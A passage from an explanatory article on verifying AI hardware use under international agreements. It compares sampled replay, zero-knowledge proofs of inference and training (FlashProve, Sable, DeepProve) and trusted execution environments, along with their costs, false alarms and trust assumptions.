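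The bigger problem is how long each replay takes. With 1,000 checkpoints, each segment is 0.1% of the run, and the Verifier's server works at 0.1% of the original speed, so replaying one segment would take as long as the whole original run. If the Prover falsified ten of the 1,000 segments, the Verifier would have to replay about 260 segments, or 26% of the run's computation, for a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment. The same server works well for inference because it can divide its computation among millions of small, separate answers.

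The Prover could take over some of this work. If it committed to a hash of the state at every step, the Verifier could pick a step, have the Prover regenerate the preceding state from the nearest checkpoint, and replay only that step. But the Prover would have to rerun half a segment on average for each check, so 300 checks would take about 15% of the run's computation.

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Checking a sample of inference could meet that target, but checking training could meet it only with much smaller samples, which would miss more.

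### Is exact replay an engineering nightmare?

A LessWrong commenter on Cankaya's draft disputed the assumption that a Prover can make its work exactly repeatable. Every part of the software has to be deterministic, including the mathematics libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler, the custom kernels and the data pipeline. Some operations have no deterministic version, and chipmakers keep much of their code closed. Any update could stop the replay from matching the original run without anyone noticing.

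The commenter accepted that someone had done this for one model's inference, but thought that requiring it for every job in a fleet of data centres would be "a stack-wide re-engineering nightmare". The requirement would slow harmless work as much as forbidden work, giving everyone a reason to move to unmonitored chips.

Cankaya replied that determinism is normal, at least for inference, if the conditions stay the same. Anyone can test this by running the same request repeatedly, as Cankaya had done. Cankaya also argued that developers have a reason to make their software more deterministic, because determinism keeps training stable, and cited DeepSeek-V4 as an example.

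The commenter then conceded the point about inference, but not about training. Determinism isn't the default in training, and each step depends on the one before, so the commenter saw no way to check a sample using little compute.

A Verifier can check a sample of training steps if the Prover saves checkpoints, as Xia and colleagues showed with ReplayAudit, but this takes substantial resources for a large model. DeepSeek's work suggests that large-scale training can also be made deterministic, though AMD had to turn off many of its fastest kernels to get matching results.

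Training would still be harder to verify even if all of it were deterministic. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the record also has to meet constraints that rule out fake histories, the problem Shavit raised. For example, the order of the data might have to come from a verifiably random process, and the code might have to be structured like ordinary training code. It is unclear which constraints would be enough.

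Some groups are now testing equipment for this. Amodo says it is building a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. DiFR accepts small differences, so the pilot doesn't depend on exact replay. Lucid runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Its independence is valuable because most of the evidence in this field comes from the people proposing the methods.

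### Mismatches without cheating

Hardware faults can make an honest Prover fail a replay. A cosmic ray or a faulty memory chip can flip a single stored bit, which in one common 16-bit format can turn 1.0 into 1.0078 or 0.5, depending on the bit. If this happens to a weight during training, the replay ends in a different state from the original segment, and the hashes don't match. Later segments still match because they start from the altered weights that the Prover committed to, so the checker can't tell from the replays whether the hardware failed or the Prover falsified that one segment.

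Software faults tend to cause many mismatches at once. If someone updates a driver on one rack and forgets to record the change, every answer from that rack may fail the check. The fault could also be in the Verifier's software, especially if the Verifier uses an emulator. So the Verifier can't judge from the number of mismatches alone whether they were deliberate.

Repeating the replay on another machine can show whether the Verifier's server was at fault, but it can't distinguish a Prover whose chip glitched from one that changed the answer.

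The parties can test the system in advance to learn how often replays fail to match by accident. Suppose the rate is one in a million and the Verifier replays a million answers a day, so it should expect about one accidental mismatch a day. If accidents are independent, the chance of five or more in a day is about 0.4%, so the parties might agree that five will trigger an investigation. Even then, an honest Prover would reach that threshold about once every nine months, so a treaty that punished the Prover without an investigation would soon punish an innocent country.

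False alarms are much more likely when the rules are about how people use a model. Checking whether the weights are on an approved list gives a yes or no, but to check whether a conversation helped someone commit fraud, MIRI's design would rely on AI programs that read the sampled text. If such a program wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, a daily sample of a million produces about 1,000 false alarms. The commenter who raised the engineering problem argued that frequent false alarms would teach the Verifier to ignore real ones, and that this limits any procedure for responding to alarms, whoever runs it.

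Cankaya's draft distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the Prover can't produce data that match a recorded hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the parties investigate. They also investigate if the three sets of machines give different results, and no result leaves the room. The first rule gives the Prover a good reason to keep backups, because losing a disk would look the same as hiding evidence.

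The draft leaves open what an investigation would involve, though it requires the parties to agree on a procedure in advance, with increasing levels of disclosure. Two states might agree on these steps:

1. Both sides repeat the replay on different machines.
2. The Prover releases the records from just before and after the mismatch into the sealed room.
3. Inspectors examine the chips, the memory error logs and the software versions.
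4. A panel decides by a fixed date whether the cause was a fault or cheating, and what happens if it can't tell.

The states need to agree on this before anything goes wrong because each step exposes more of the Prover's secrets. After a mismatch, a guilty Prover would want to stop at the first step, and an innocent one might too, for fear that the Verifier is using the investigation to spy. The Verifier would want to go straight to the third step. If neither state knows yet which of them will be accused, they are more likely to choose rules that are fair to both. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be the Prover in its own data centres and the Verifier in the other's.

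The last step matters most for deterrence and is also the hardest to negotiate, because the parties can neither ignore every unexplained mismatch nor punish every one. They could compromise by increasing the sampling rate after each unexplained mismatch, which would make a real cheat more likely to fail another check.

### Money, chips and old software

A client can pay for replay as part of its contract, but a regulator needs a budget for it. The regulator could charge developers a fee and buy its own machines, so that it doesn't depend on theirs. When two states check each other, each has a reason to pay, though a poorer country might not be able to afford many checks.

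The Verifier also needs suitable chips, unless it uses an emulator. A rival state might be unable to buy them, or might not trust the ones it bought. Under MIRI's design, the Verifier doesn't have to trust the fast chips, so the Prover could supply them.

Keeping the software working for years may be harder. Cankaya wants the Verifier to be able to recheck old records with better inspection programs, because a cheat can't know what future programs will detect. But a rerun next year needs this year's drivers, libraries and kernels, which may no longer be available.

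The records also take up space. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, three months of records fill about 15 petabytes, about as much as the 1,000 checkpoints. The Prover also needs to keep, or be able to recreate, everything else that crossed the taps, such as file transfers, and nobody has yet measured how much of this other traffic there is in an AI data centre. It doesn't need to keep the model's internal values, which would take up far more space.

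The Prover has the licences and expertise to maintain old software, but little reason to do so if the records might count against it. The Verifier has a reason to keep the software working, but may not have the right to hold another company's code. The two could keep a complete copy in the sealed room, with a hash to show that nobody has changed it, and replay an old record every month to check that the software still runs.

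## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware as ways to avoid disclosure

To replay a computation, a Verifier needs machines that can read the Prover's weights and data, even if those machines sit in a sealed room. Two other methods leave the secrets with the Prover. In a zero-knowledge proof, the Prover shows mathematically that it did a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. In a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip reads the secrets, does the check and reports only the result.

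### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

1. The Prover commits to the model's weights.
2. After answering a request, it writes the computation as equations.
3. It produces a proof that all the equations hold for the committed weights.
4. The Verifier checks the proof, which takes far less work than running a large model.

For the second step, suppose a small part of a model multiplies the inputs 2 and 4 by the secret weights 3 and 5, adds the products, divides by 8 and rounds down. The Prover writes 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 and 26 = 8 × 3 + 2, so the result is 3. It must also show that the remainder is on a list of the whole numbers from 0 to 7, because otherwise it could claim a result of 1 and a remainder of 18. For functions such as exponentials, the Prover uses longer lists of inputs and outputs.

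A language model needs an enormous number of these equations. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that commits to about 117 billion numbers to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters produced a text of 4,096 tokens.

The third step checks many equations at once. It rearranges each equation so that it should come to zero, multiplies each one by a random number, and adds up the results. The total is zero if all the equations hold, and almost certainly not zero if any of them fails. Solberg calculates that a false proof would pass about once in 10³¹ attempts. Sampled replay, by contrast, usually misses a single false segment.

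The Verifier doesn't have the numbers, so the Prover computes the total. A series of short exchanges then reduces the Prover's claim about the total to a claim about one random combination of the committed numbers. To support that last claim, the Prover uses an error-correcting code. Before committing, it encodes its record at twice the length, so that changing one number changes more than half of the encoded version. Opening a modest number of random positions is then enough to expose even a tiny change.

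In practice, the random numbers come from a hash of everything the Prover has committed to, so nobody has to be present to supply them and anyone can check the proof later. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the Prover mixes random values into its record, so the places it opens reveal nothing about the weights.

### Why determinism still matters

The equations in a zero-knowledge proof use whole numbers, and each calculation must have exactly one right answer. Ordinary inference can give different answers for the same input because its rounding depends on factors such as batch size. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and follows set rounding rules. The proof applies only to that version, so the company has to serve it to customers for the proof to cover what they use.

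The two versions don't always give the same answers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text, and scored 81.8% on the MMLU exam, down from 83.2%. A common 8-bit version agreed with the original at 95.5% of positions and lost 0.2 points on the exam. An evaluator who tested the original would have to test the whole-number version too, because a good safety score for one doesn't guarantee a good score for the other.

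Proof systems also use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock, 3 and 15 are the same hour, so an equation can hold in modular arithmetic but be false in ordinary arithmetic. Sable's numbers wrap around at about 2.1 billion, and sums inside a language model can get that large. Without limits on the size of every number, a Prover could change the computation and still pass.

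### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's mixture-of-experts model, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

The time per batch given below comes from Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The other figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

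| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 221–226 seconds on one H100 chip with 24 processor cores |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Computing, compared with ordinary inference | 72 times as much chip time, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

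FlashProve needs about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens when it proves 24 requests together. Only one earlier system had proved the same model's output, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

However, most of those tokens are text the model reads. By default, as Solberg points out, each proof checks only one new token, the model's most likely continuation of the text. FlashProve therefore uses about nine seconds of chip time for each token it checks. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve can't check whether the company picked tokens at random in the agreed way or detect that it cut a reply short. The limit of 1,024 tokens per request also rules out long conversations and most work by agents.

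The proofs' security depends on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts true statements, rejects false ones except with a tiny probability, and hides the weights. These guarantees cover the protocol, but the fast programs people would use have only passed tests. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof.

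A bug in the proving program might leak the weights, but a correct verifier would still reject a false statement. Anthropic itself describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress".

### Proofs of whole replies and test scores

Sable proves every token of a reply, including any random choices and the point at which the model stopped. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip, about 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. It has handled up to 16,384 tokens. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Sable is therefore most useful for open models, when the Verifier could legally run the model but doesn't have the chips.

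*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every token, and its proofs are zero-knowledge. It is slower and was tested on smaller models, proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. A Verifier needs only 1 to 3.7 seconds to check the result.

A developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a secret model got its claimed test score. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that researchers first demonstrated this in 2024 on small networks, the largest with about 250,000 parameters.

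FlashProve makes zero-knowledge proofs of a large model's answers look feasible, at least on multiple-choice tests, where one token gives the answer. MMLU has 14,042 questions. If each fits into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 36 hours. A Verifier could instead ask for proofs of 300 random answers after the developer had committed to all of them, which would take about 50 minutes. This would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had altered 1% of the answers. An agent's run is much harder to prove, because it can take many thousands of tokens.

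### Proving only a sample

Sampling also makes proofs practical for everyday use. Suppose a company answers a million requests a day and publishes a hash of each request and answer. Each day, the Verifier picks 100 at random and asks for proofs. If each proof takes 72 times as much computing as the original answer, 100 proofs add less than 1% to the day's computing. If the company secretly used another model for 1% of requests, the Verifier would very probably pick at least one of them within three days. The company couldn't produce a valid proof for a swapped answer unless the committed model happened to give the same one.

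But the company doesn't know in advance which answers the Verifier will pick, so it has to run the whole-number model for every customer. When Solberg's system served 32 requests at a time, it generated 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for an ordinary 8-bit version. A slowdown of that size would cost the company far more than the proofs.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this slowdown by leaving the company's ordinary software in place. The Prover commits to the intermediate results of each answer, then proves a random selection of small pieces of the calculation, each within a tolerance for rounding. This brings back the weakness of tolerance checks, and Song doesn't claim to catch a company that alters a few tokens. By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong, which is enough to catch a company that uses a cheaper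 model for the whole answer. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

Song needs so many samples because a hash supplies the random choices, so a dishonest Prover can retry in private until the selection misses the false pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the pieces are false, 105 samples keep the Prover's chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, because 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. Song takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. If the Verifier drew the samples after the Prover had committed, as in ReplayAudit, the Prover would get only one attempt and 40 samples per group would be enough.

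Song's prototype has produced proofs for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 450 seconds of chip time and a smaller sample of 153 pieces. Song has not yet shown that this version keeps everything secret.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check even less of the computation:

1. The Prover commits to the value of every neuron in the network.
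2. The Verifier picks a random output neuron and asks for its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it.
3. It uses the committed weights to check that the inputs give the output.
4. It picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the original request.

Checking isolated neurons worked less well than checking a path from output to input. The values from two different models often fail the check only in the later layers, which a path always passes through but a check of isolated neurons can miss.

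The Prover's work takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker. It covers cases where the Prover used a model that behaves substantially differently, but the method might not catch a Prover that changed a few answers. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of forging the values failed. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that forgery is hard in general but haven't proved it. The method also reveals some of the weights and internal values to the Verifier, so it doesn't solve the secrecy problem.

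### A design for proving training

Training is much harder to prove than inference. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one existing system can prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds. At that speed, proving a 100-step run would take about seven hours. Pretraining takes far more steps and updates all the weights.

In June 2026, they proposed a design for large pretraining runs. It combines sampled replay with zero-knowledge proofs:

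1. Before training, the Prover commits to the model's structure, the data and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the Prover publishes hashes of six sets of values from each layer. Network taps hash the traffic between machines, so the Prover can't invent the whole record.
3. The Verifier picks a step, and the Prover reruns it on its own chips.
4. The Prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that the values from the rerun match the earlier hashes, and that a random selection of them follows from the committed weights and data.

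The proof checks the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually did, so it doesn't need a whole-number model. But the rerun has to match the original bit for bit, or even an honest Prover can't produce the proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months, and that it would add roughly 2–10% to the work done during training for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. An earlier estimate for proving training was about 500,000 times the original computation. The new figure is much lower partly because the Prover proves only samples, and partly because the figure excludes the computation needed to make the proofs.

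Most of the 2–10% comes from making training deterministic. That part has some experimental support from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips, but the total is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. When several chips share the work of one layer, current deterministic settings can reduce the communication speed between them by 64–89%, so the design needs new software. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, and the paper lists thirteen open problems.

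### Replay inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment relies on a secret key that the chipmaker gives each chip, instead of a zero-knowledge proof. When a program starts in the sealed area, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash. The Verifier checks the signature to confirm which program is running, and that program can then read data that the Verifier isn't allowed to see. If the program is a reproducible build, the Verifier can compile the public source code and confirm that the result has the same hash.

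In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use sealed areas to check companies that fine-tune secret models on a client's data. In their system, AFTUNE, training runs on ordinary chips because the sealed area usually has too little memory. The sealed area replays small blocks of the training afterwards.

A block might cover four layers of the model over three training steps. A 32-layer model trained for 300 steps would then have 8 × 100 = 800 blocks. The company saves the values that pass from one block to the next, including the weights and the optimizer's state, and sends their hashes to the client. When the client picks a block, the sealed area checks the saved values against the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports whether it matches.

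Neighbouring blocks share the values at their boundary, so a company can't produce blocks that each look right alone but contradict each other. The model can be any size, as long as each array of weights fits in the sealed area's memory. Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on several open models and report modest overhead. AFTUNE can also check inference, as EigenAI's committee does.

AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences, partly because the training and the replay can use different kinds of chip. Like other tolerance checks, it may miss small changes. It also checks only a sample of blocks, so it will usually miss a single false block.

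### Whom the Verifier has to trust

With a zero-knowledge proof, the Verifier has to trust the hash functions, the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, which it could write itself. The Prover has to trust that the proof hides its secrets.

Song notes that with secure hardware, the Verifier has to trust the chipmaker's keys and software. It also has to trust that nobody can extract secrets from the chip through side channels, such as its power use. Jin and colleagues exclude hardware attacks from their analysis. A business client may be willing to trust the chipmaker, which has little to gain from helping a cloud company cheat.

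Rival states have better reasons to refuse. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China might worry that the US government could obtain a signing key or have a hidden weakness built into the chips. The United States might worry that Chinese laboratories could take a chip apart and extract its key. Anyone with the key could sign a report for a program that had never run in the sealed area. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider dependence on a few companies a liability for international agreements, and estimate that purpose-built verification chips would take six to ten years. The two states could avoid relying on one chipmaker if each supplied its own replay server.

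| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Verifier sees | The weights and inputs; for training, also checkpoints and data | The commitment, the request and the answer, and usually the model's structure | Hashes and the result of the check |
| Whom or what the Verifier must trust | Its own replay server | The hash functions and the checking program | The chipmaker and the chip's physical security |
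| Computing for each item checked | About the same as the original on matching chips | About 72–94 times the original for FlashProve | One rerun, often on a slower processor |
| Largest model shown | 235 billion parameters for repeated inference, 14 billion for fine-tuning, 1.6 billion for pretraining | 400 billion for inference | Several open models; the design sets no limit on total size |
| Is training covered? | Yes, for small models and fine-tuning | Single fine-tuning steps; only a design for pretraining | Yes, for fine-tuning |

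A company could plausibly already let a regulator check a model's short answers without revealing its weights, by providing zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of those answers. For checks on training, the company would have to show the regulator its records or persuade the regulator to trust a chipmaker.

Like replay, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware can't detect work that the Prover doesn't declare. A proof shows that the Prover has a correct record of a computation, but not which chips ran it.
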